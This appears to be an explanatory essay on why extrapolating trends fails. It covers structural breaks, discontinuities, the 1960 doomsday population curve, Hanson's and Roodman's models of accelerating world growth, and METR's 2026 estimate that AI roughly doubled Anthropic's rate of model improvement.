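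Extrapolating the trend in top travel speed worked at first. In 1953, members of the US Air Force's research office plotted the fastest speeds ever achieved, from horses to jets, and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the former rocket engineer G. Harry Stine explained that the curve kept steepening because a new kind of vehicle always took over as the previous kind approached its practical limit. The curve still bent upwards when he used logarithmic scales for both speed and time. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and, by the same method, that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

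The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 25,000 mph in 1969, and nobody had travelled faster by 2013, when the blog Observational Epidemiology discussed the record. Jet aircraft speeds levelled off too. An SR-71 flew at 2,193 mph in July 1976, and Woolen's *Mission Possible* reports that its record still stood forty years later. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, attributes this to the limits of the engines and a lack of will to pay for anything better. An engineer might have foreseen the first limit and an economist the second, but neither was visible in the speed curve.

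A plateau can also end. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, describes eleven technology series in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). The series include 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. The group identified these periods by eye, so the averages are rough, but they suggest that a twenty-year plan based on one technical measure could easily run into a plateau.

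When one technology levels off, progress may move to another field. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who observed that people around 1950 expected the big improvements to come in transport and overlooked computing. Stross also suggested that a series of overlapping S-curves could look like hyperbolic growth. Saturation in one technology is therefore weak evidence that technology as a whole is slowing.

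Forecasters also commonly make the opposite mistake of announcing saturation too early, and Astral Codex Ten lists examples. United Nations forecasters repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. A more recent example concerns AI. METR (2026), which tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and placed its inflection point in June 2025, already in the past. They stressed that the data alone could not rule out either an S-curve or continued exponential growth. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released landed above their curve.

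### Discontinuities and nuclear explosives

AI Impacts collected historical cases to find out how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

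Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 63 events that produced jumps of at least ten years. Many apparent jumps came from sparse or erratic data, where no trend was clear enough to break. AI Impacts therefore called a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend, and "large" if it was at least a hundred years. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

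On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which implies roughly a 2% chance of one in any twenty-year period. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But several of the trends cover centuries of slow change and poor records, which lowers the average.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, a huge British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

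Nuclear weapons pass this test more easily. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how much TNT would match a kilogram of each. The "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 was about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend starting with gunpowder, and more than 3,000 years ahead of either a straight-line trend or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder. These figures slightly understate the jump, because they count the whole weight of the nuclear bomb but only the explosive material in conventional weapons.

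Grace (2015) points out in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions typically store about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with a wide gap between the two. Chemists could have improved explosives for centuries without crossing that gap, and their record of improvement gave no sign that physicists would cross it.

Yet the same bomb was not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself in 1920. The comparison is rough and favours TNT, since it leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, a military planner who tracked explosive power per dollar might have seen no break in 1945, even though the jump in power per kilogram was the largest on record.

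### Changes in the growth rate

Some inventions change the rate of progress as well as the level. According to AI Impacts, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press, so annual growth rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%. The estimates are fifty or a hundred years apart, so they don't show exactly when the change happened.

AI is a recent case with much more frequent data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data on each of four measures of what AI models can do, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work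 through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast, so this case combines a discontinuity with a break in the rate.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers have focused and computers can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. Several other accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so the evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it has settled at a new steady rate. Feedback could produce a similar pattern.

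The estimated date of the break has also moved. Epoch AI first calculated that its main index, which combines many tests, rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. It also found that METR's measure had sped up by 40% in October 2024. But METR's original data, published five months later in March 2025, still showed a smooth trend.

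A faster rate may not last. The flight airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. Anyone who waited for solid evidence of the new rate before using it in forecasts would have started using it shortly before it ended.

### Why past data cannot warn of a break

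A structural break changes the process that produces the data, so earlier figures describe only the old process. *SynForecast* (2026) shows this with sets of 300 artificial monthly series, each paired with a copy that has a single sudden shift in level. The original and the copy were identical until the shift, so a forecaster working just before it could not have told them apart by any method.

Methods differ in how much a past shift affects their forecasts. A statistical model that used the whole history lost a little accuracy from any shift six or more months before the forecast. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older shifts but made large errors when a shift fell within those months.

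In work from the 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that economic forecasts fail persistently mainly because a series' mean or slope shifts. Such a shift makes one forecast after another wrong in the same direction. Other changes, such as shocks taking longer to fade, also make forecasts less accurate, but those errors tend to cancel out over time.

A model from Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting, helps to show why. Each year's value is a fraction *ρ* of the previous year's, plus a constant *c* and a random shock:

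*y*ₜ = *ρy*ₜ₋₁ + *c* + *e*ₜ

The long-run mean of this series is *c*/(1 − *ρ*). Let *y* be an economy's growth rate in per cent, with *ρ* = 0.5 and *c* = 1.5, so growth averages 3%. Suppose *c* rises to 3, which raises average growth to 6%. Once growth reaches 6%, a forecaster who still uses the old constant predicts 4.5% for the next year, 3.75% for the year after and eventually 3%. When growth stays at 6%, the forecaster predicts the same slowdown again. Projecting the latest growth rate forward, instead of predicting a return to the old average, would fix the problem, but only after the break has happened.

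A trend can break even when its cause is understood. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can change under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. For example, unemployment had for years tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government accepts permanently higher inflation to keep unemployment down, workers and firms come to expect that inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

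The Lucas critique was about policy, but a new technology can also change the choices people face. How far people travelled in the age of horses would have been a poor guide to how far they would travel by train.

*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews methods economists use to detect a break in past data and estimate its date when that date is unknown. These methods need data from before and after the break. A clear run of bad forecasts may not indicate a break, because the shocks may only have become larger. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) therefore cautions against automatically abandoning a model whose forecasts have got worse.

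### A twenty-year forecast with and without a break

Suppose an economy has grown by 3% a year for 50 years, with random noise of 2% a year. For a random walk with drift, the standard error of a twenty-year forecast is:

0.02 × √(20 + 20²/50) = 0.106

That is about 11% in logarithms. The central forecast is that the economy will grow to 1.8 times its present size, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 2.2 times.

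If growth instead rises to 6% as soon as the forecast begins, the logarithm of the outcome moves by:

20 × ln(1.06/1.03) = 0.57

This is more than five standard errors, and the economy grows to 3.2 times its present size. Even if the rise comes after ten years, it grows to 2.4 times its present size, which is still outside the 95% range.

If shocks are normally distributed, the formula gives a chance of about one in 30 million that the outcome will be this far above the forecast. But that calculation assumes underlying growth stays at 3%, so it leaves out the chance that growth will change. Another 50 years of steady data would reduce the standard error to about 10% and make the same outcome look even less likely, but it would not necessarily make a break in the trend less likely.

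Larger breaks can also be confirmed sooner. With the same noise, if the rate rose from 3% to 6%, the new average would typically be two standard errors above the old one after about two years. For a rise from 3% to 4%, this would take about 26 years, longer than a twenty-year plan lasts. Both figures assume that the analyst knows when the break happened. If the date is unknown, confirming the break requires stronger evidence and takes longer.

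### The case against expecting breaks

Large breaks are rare, and forecasters usually recognise them only afterwards. Forecasters who react to every surprise will mistake a lot of noise for change. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* keeps the old trend after one surprisingly high figure and generally starts a new one only at the third point.

Reacting quickly to new data also makes forecasts less accurate when the trend hasn't changed. In the example above, using only the last five years of data raises the standard error from 11% to 20%, and using only the latest year raises it to 41%. Farmer and Lafond's tests on technology costs also found that long histories gave better forecasts.

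Predicting a break outright is even worse. If growth has a 5% chance of doubling from 3% to 6%, a forecaster who predicts 6% will be badly wrong 95 times in 100, while one who predicts 3% will be badly wrong only five times.

This is a strong argument for using the trend as the single most likely path. But planners also need to know the range of outcomes they may face, and a small chance of a break widens that range considerably. In the example, a 5% chance of an immediate rise to 6% growth increases the standard deviation of the outcome from 11% to 16%, so the possible break accounts for more than half of the variance.

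A commenter on the essay *Generalizing from One Trend* makes a similar distinction about *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that predicted a huge rise in US share prices shortly before the market crashed. The commenter considers the prediction reasonable but the confidence in it ridiculous. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) finds that traditional methods generally cannot predict the most extreme scenarios. It recommends that forecasters also examine "wild cards", which are unlikely developments that would have a large impact.

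Estimates of how likely a trend is to break vary widely. For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, the law gives a trend that has lasted 50 years a 29% chance of changing in the next 20, and one that has lasted 150 years a 12% chance. These figures cover changes of any size and in either direction, so the chance that growth will double must be lower, though even a 1% chance is far higher than one in 30 million. People who know something about a trend's causes should be able to make better estimates.

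A power company that expects demand to grow by 3% a year will plan to supply about 1.8 times as much electricity in twenty years. If demand grew by 6% a year instead, it would need to supply about 3.2 times as much. Building for that now would be wasteful, but the company could reasonably check whether a site has room to expand before choosing it.

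## When growth speeds itself up: population and the world economy

Feedback can raise a growth rate year after year without any change in the underlying process. For most of history, the growth rates of world population and gross world product rose as the totals got larger. Since 1960, researchers have tried several times to extend this acceleration rather than the latest growth rate, which seems to avoid the main problem with simple extrapolation. Their curves fitted thousands of years of history well, but reached infinity within a human lifetime, and the earliest predicted dates have now passed.

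### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let *y* be the size of a population or an economy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the equation for growth with feedback as:

d*y*/d*t* = *sy*¹⁺ᴮ

Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, *sy*ᴮ. The constant *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is always *s* and growth is exponential. If *B* is negative, the growth rate falls as the quantity gets larger. If *B* is positive, the growth rate rises, and each doubling in size multiplies it by 2ᴮ.

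Solving the equation takes three steps:

1. Collect the terms in *y* on one side: *y*⁻¹⁻ᴮ d*y* = *s* d*t*.
2. Integrate from the starting size, *y*₀: (*y*₀⁻ᴮ − *y*⁻ᴮ)/*B* = *st*.
3. Rearrange: *y*⁻ᴮ = *y*₀⁻ᴮ − *sBt*.

When *B* is positive, *y*⁻ᴮ gets smaller as *y* gets larger. The last line shows that *y*⁻ᴮ falls by the same amount, *sB*, every year. It therefore reaches zero at a finite date, and at that date *y* is infinite. Since the growth rate at the start, *g*, equals *sy*₀ᴮ, the waiting time has a simple form:

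years until infinity = 1/(*Bg*)

With growth of 3% and *B* = 1, the wait is 33 years, as in the earlier hyperbolic example. Weaker feedback postpones the date but doesn't remove it. The wait is 67 years with *B* = 0.5 and 333 years with *B* = 0.1.

When *B* = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so infinitely many cannot fit into any finite period.

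### How more people could mean faster growth

The usual explanation for a positive *B* is that more people produce more ideas. In 1960 the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population contains more geniuses, and that everyone can benefit from their discoveries. Later economists, notably Ronald Lee and Michael Kremer, combined this with Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until most people live near subsistence.

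Suppose that farming methods determine how many people the land can feed, that population always grows to that number, and that each person has the same small chance of an idea that raises harvests by a given percentage. Twice as many people will then have twice as many ideas, so harvests and population will grow twice as fast. The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to population, as in the equation with *B* = 1. If ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, *B* is smaller.

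Ideas can have this effect because many people can use one at the same time, while a field or a tool serves only a few. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) illustrates this with an economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, like building a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy produces twice as much, so output quadruples. When people reinvest this output at the same rates, every input triples in the next generation, and output rises another ninefold.

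For growth to speed itself up, more people or wealth must lead to more ideas, and the wealth from those ideas must support more people who can have ideas. A long record of accelerating growth shows that both conditions held in the past, but not that they will hold in the future.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this equation to world population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, and fruit flies in milk bottles do follow an S-curve. *Doomsday* argued that people differ because they can communicate and form "coalitions". Humanity could then act almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition might play better.

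They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

*N* = *K*/*τᵏ*

Here *N* is the number of people and *τ* is the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. In the best fit, the curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, with *K* equal to 179 billion and *k* equal to 0.990. In the notation above, *B* is 1/*k*, or 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

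The decimal 0.87 corresponds to the middle of November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years remained until 2026.87. Raising that number to the power 0.990 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives the curve's value for that date, 2.8 billion people. The curve's growth rate at any date is *k*/*τ*, which is 1.5% a year for 1960. The table compares the curve with rounded United Nations estimates.

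| Mid-year | Curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

For about three decades the forecast was good, though slightly too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says it began to fail around 1993, halfway to the predicted date. The error then grew very quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on this curve population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. In October 2025 the curve gave a population of about 160 billion. The actual figure was 8.25 billion, according to the UN data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

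The forecast's failure was visible in the growth rate long before it was visible in the total population. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the curve's rate was only 1.7%, and then declined. During the 1980s population grew by about 20%, while the curve rose by 27%. Yet in 1990, more than twenty years after growth had begun to slow, the world still had more people than the curve predicted, because the fast growth of the 1960s and 1970s had put it ahead.

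### How seriously the authors meant it

The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional, saying that population would approach infinity on that date if it grew as it had over the previous two millennia. Much of the text was playful. The paper extended the curve backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and put it 200 billion years ago, about eight times astronomers' estimate of the age of the universe at the time. It predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". It also discussed proposals to send surplus people into space, and regretted that the travellers could not have permits to return.

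The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that models of a stationary population were hopeless and to urge people to act on population growth. Rocha also sees in it a wider argument that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

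"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also made some more earnest claims. It stated that technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations, and predicted "with considerable confidence" that this would continue for at least three more. It also claimed to predict doomsday to within about ten years, because it was extending the evidence by only 4%.

That percentage understates the extrapolation because it measures years instead of doublings. On their curve, population had doubled almost five times in the nearly 2,000 years between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

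The stated margin of error doesn't account for the forecast's error either. Moving the date when the curve reaches infinity later by twice the margin, to 2037, while keeping the curve's value for 1960, still gives more than 12 billion people in 2020. The margin covered errors in fitting a hyperbola to past estimates, but not the possibility that population would stop following one.

### Why population stopped accelerating

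Population stopped following the curve because of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fell first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improved, while families in many countries kept having many children. This explains why population rose above the curve in the decades after 1960. Birth rates then fell too. According to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, women had an average of 5.3 children in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and about 2.2 in 2026.

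The economist Oded Galor attributes much of this fall to technology itself. As production came to depend on skills, parents had reason to have fewer children and spend more on each child's education. People kept producing ideas that raised output, but the extra output went mainly into higher incomes instead of larger populations. Since 1968 the population has more than doubled while its growth rate has more than halved. A fit to those years alone would give a negative *B*.

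Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, whose last section proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and expected this to be extremely hard. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families. The birth rate did fall by roughly that much, in most countries mainly because parents chose to have fewer children.

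The new trend is also hard to extrapolate. The United Nations (2024) expected population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. An August 2026 study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimates that world fertility has probably just fallen below the level that keeps population steady in the long run (reported in Kurs, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*). In their model, population peaks at 9 billion in 2056 (reported by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, *新研究*, 2026). The two forecasts start from nearly the same population but differ by about thirty years on when it will begin to shrink.

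### Hanson's sequence of growth regimes

Gross world product has kept growing faster than population because output per person has risen. It may be a better measure than population of a society's capacity to innovate. Two researchers have fitted very different models to its long history.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described it as a few growth regimes, each with a steady rate. He used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, with different figures for the distant past, to cover the last two million years. His preferred model, in a revision from May 2000, has three regimes:

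| Regime | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

In Hanson's account, a fast-growing activity usually slows when the size of the whole economy limits it. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else begins to grow at its pace. His formula allows such a change to be sudden or gradual. It gives a sudden switch to farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for land. It gives a gradual switch to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

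The world economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next regime speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson was much less certain about when this might happen, with possible dates ranging from 1976 to 2120 depending on what he assumed past regimes had in common.

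He also worked out how such a change would look to people living through it. In his example, the new regime first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it makes the growth rate 6% higher than it would have been. That would turn growth of 3% into about 3.2%, a change so small that few economists would recognise it as a new era. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

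Hanson compared his model with a hyperbola. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, only a few years after he wrote, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.7% for his three-regime model. His model fit better partly because it had more parameters to adjust: three growth rates, three starting levels and two transition speeds.

A fairer test uses only early data to predict later growth. Hanson fitted his models to figures up to 1900 and forecast the twentieth century, in which output rose 37-fold. A version that added four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The three-regime version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold, because it placed the full arrival of industry in 2060.

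Growth since then has been slower than Hanson's formula implies. When two regimes contribute equally in the formula, the economy's growth rate is the average of theirs. That implies growth of between 5% and 6% a year in 2020, on the way to more than 11%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. De Long's figures include an allowance for better and more varied products that adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, but this closes less than half the gap. The industrial regime with a 6.3-year doubling time has not appeared on schedule, so it is an unreliable basis for calculating the speed of the regime after it.

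### Roodman's random process

Roodman's model has no separate regimes. He fitted a single accelerating process to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and added random shocks so that history could have turned out differently:

d*Y* = (*sY*¹⁺ᴮ + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* · *Y*¹⁺ᴮ) d*W*

The first term is the feedback equation. The second allows for a constant rate of loss or gain, such as tools wearing out. The last adds a random change at every instant, and *σ* sets its strength. A plague or an early invention therefore affects everything that comes later. In twenty simulated histories that all start from the actual output of 10,000 BC, one economy explodes by 3000 BC and others still have not by AD 5000.

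In the version that Roodman slightly prefers, *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. When he ran 10,000 simulations from the same starting point, actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations that start from 2019, the median year for reaching infinity is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible but avoidable, but the calculated chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation will continue to hold.

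Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He presents the model as an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. He contrasts it with an inside view, which reasons from the details of the case. On that view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up. He thinks each view exposes weaknesses in the other.

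He reads the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that will matter at higher growth rates. For example, new inventions take time to spread, and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy from the Sun. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated economy took off and then collapsed as the resources ran out. He concludes that the long-run record points to instability, which could mean an explosion, a collapse or a mixture of the two.

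### Guesswork in the ancient data

Roodman estimated world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion by multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by $400 each, a standard allowance for subsistence. For many later dates he had population estimates but no income estimates, so he assumed that income had risen in step with population. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures he used, admitted that they had occasionally guessed.

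Roodman tested how much such errors matter. He changed all the figures by amounts that reflect their uncertainty, multiplying or dividing the oldest by 2.7 and hardly altering the newest. Lower ancient figures moved the median date of infinity from 2047 to 2050, and higher ones moved it to 2043. Switching from Roodman's figures to De Long's had a larger effect, moving the date from 2031 to 2022 when both series ended in 2000.

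These tests reduce the concern about a consistent bias in one direction, but they do not cover every pattern of error. For instance, if scholars have missed several ancient booms and collapses, the true history may be less smooth than any of these series.

It is beyond reasonable doubt that population growth has accelerated. If population had always grown at today's 0.8% a year, there would have been only one person alive less than 2,900 years ago, long after the pyramids were built. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of human existence. The data are too poor to show whether it sped up smoothly or in steps, and forecasts depend heavily on which is true.

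### Too few transitions

Hanson based his forecast on two changes of regime, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. He got a third speed-up factor by adding the transition from a much earlier period when animal brains were growing larger, although brain size isn't a measure of output. The three factors are similar, ranging from about 144 to 246, and he remarked on how precise an estimate they gave. But agreement among two or three cases is weak evidence of a law, particularly when the researcher has chosen how to divide history into regimes, because a different division would give different factors. His four-part version, which inserted a regime with a 58-year doubling time between farming and industry, implied that the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years.

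Roodman's approach uses every observation and treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as ordinary fluctuations around one curve, so it appears to avoid this problem. To test whether they were ordinary, he fitted the model to the data up to a given date and compared the next observation with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included some of the faster growth. Since 1990, output has been persistently low relative to the simulations.

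If Roodman's model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Long runs of each suggest that growth entered a new regime in the nineteenth century, as Hanson's model assumes, and has since stopped accelerating. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. He still sees it as a virtue of his model that its failures can be measured, and he warns against declaring a new era whenever the data depart from a simple pattern.

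The model's results also depend on where the data start. When Roodman extended the data back to one million BC, the fitted model gave early humanity a 98% chance of never achieving lasting growth. With data from 10,000 BC onwards, lasting growth was almost certain from the start. He prefers the later date partly because language had already changed how ideas spread by then. That is a sensible reason, but it implies that the full record contains at least one structural break and that one equation can't describe all of it.

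### Two centuries of steady growth

Recent history is the hardest evidence to reconcile with models of accelerating growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Over that time the country became much richer and employed far more scientists and engineers, yet growth in output per person did not keep speeding up. The US figures are especially useful because the country has long been at or near the technological frontier, whereas a poorer country can speed up its growth simply by copying methods from elsewhere.

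Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be so steady. The standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth only because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. If wealth can pay for research, and research increases wealth, the same model usually produces acceleration or decay. Some economists argue that steady population growth keeps economic growth steady, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per person held up. Roodman therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer acceleration.

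Tom Davidson, who studied Roodman's model while preparing his own report on long-run growth, at first found this persuasive but later came to favour theories in which each further improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Steady progress then requires a steadily growing number of researchers, which is roughly what the world has had. These theories can explain both why growth once accelerated and why it has since been steady. Before about 1880, higher output led to more people, and so to more ideas. After that, fertility fell even as incomes rose, so higher output no longer led to more people.

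Davidson also objects that Roodman's model bases its forecast on the size of the economy and not directly on its recent growth rate. The model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, about twice the recent world average and more than three times the rate in the richest countries. Under the waiting-time formula with *B* at 0.55, an economy now growing at 7% would reach infinity in 26 years, compared with 52 years at 3.5% and 91 years at 2%. When Davidson adjusted the model to start from actual growth rates, the median date for reaching 30% annual growth moved from 2043 to about 2075 with a starting rate of 3.5%, and to 2110 or later with a starting rate of 2%. He gives the adjusted versions more weight as forecasts but doesn't claim they are better models, since recent growth may have been unusually slow.

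Davidson has the stronger case for the next few decades. His explanation identifies which link broke, and the fall in fertility is very well documented. Roodman is still right that steady growth needs an explanation and may not last. The theories Davidson favours imply a gradual slowdown if the population stops growing, because the number of researchers must eventually stop growing too. A planner who accepts these theories has no reason to treat 3% growth as permanent.

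### When the driver changes

The date of infinity has tended to move as new data arrive. The table lists the fits discussed above and a population fit by Roodman.

| Fit | Data end in | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Population, von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 2026 |
| World output, Hanson's best hyperbola | 2000 | 2004 |
| World output, Roodman's model with De Long's data | 2000 | 2022 |
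| World output, Roodman's model with his own data | 2000 | 2031 |
| World output, Roodman's model with his own data | 2019 | 2047 |
| Population, Roodman's model | 2019 | 2175 |

Fitted to data through 2000, Roodman's model projected that world economic output would become infinite in 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved that date to 2047, still 28 years ahead. For population, six more decades of data and a different fitting method moved the date back by about a century and a half. The methods and data vary too much for an exact comparison, but the later dates in both cases reflect growth that has been slower than an accelerating curve requires.

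Continuing an acceleration is therefore still extrapolation. It assumes that growth will keep strengthening its own sources, which is a stronger assumption than that those sources will stay the same, and its errors compound faster. Von Foerster's hyperbola implied that the population was growing by 1.5% a year in 1960. Extending that rate to 2000 gives about 5.1 billion people, 18% too few, while the hyperbola gives a figure 14% too high. By 2020, the constant-rate forecast was 13% too low, while the hyperbola gave more than three and a half times the actual population.

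Growth could still accelerate again. The old feedback stopped when extra output no longer led to more people, who would have had more ideas. It could resume if something else supplied those ideas, as AI systems might if they could do research. A curve fitted to data from the period when output raised population can't show whether or when that will happen. Forecasters have to examine how much output goes into research, how many researchers it supports, and how much each one adds to what people can produce.

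## AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. If better systems speed up that research, AI could improve at an increasing rate even if the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. AI companies are therefore currently the best place to test whether a technology is changing its own rate of progress, although most of the relevant data are confidential.

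### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Staff from the AI evaluation group METR worked for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

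METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

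Outsiders can check only some of this and have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

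Anthropic's public statements had been slightly more cautious. Its August risk report described the help from AI as substantial but short of doubling the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the report's private version to calculate an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 on one indicator. The private version also said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

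### The index behind the estimate

The published part of METR's case depends mainly on one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says it covers more than 40. A single benchmark can't measure further progress once models answer nearly everything correctly, but an index can keep rising as harder benchmarks are added.

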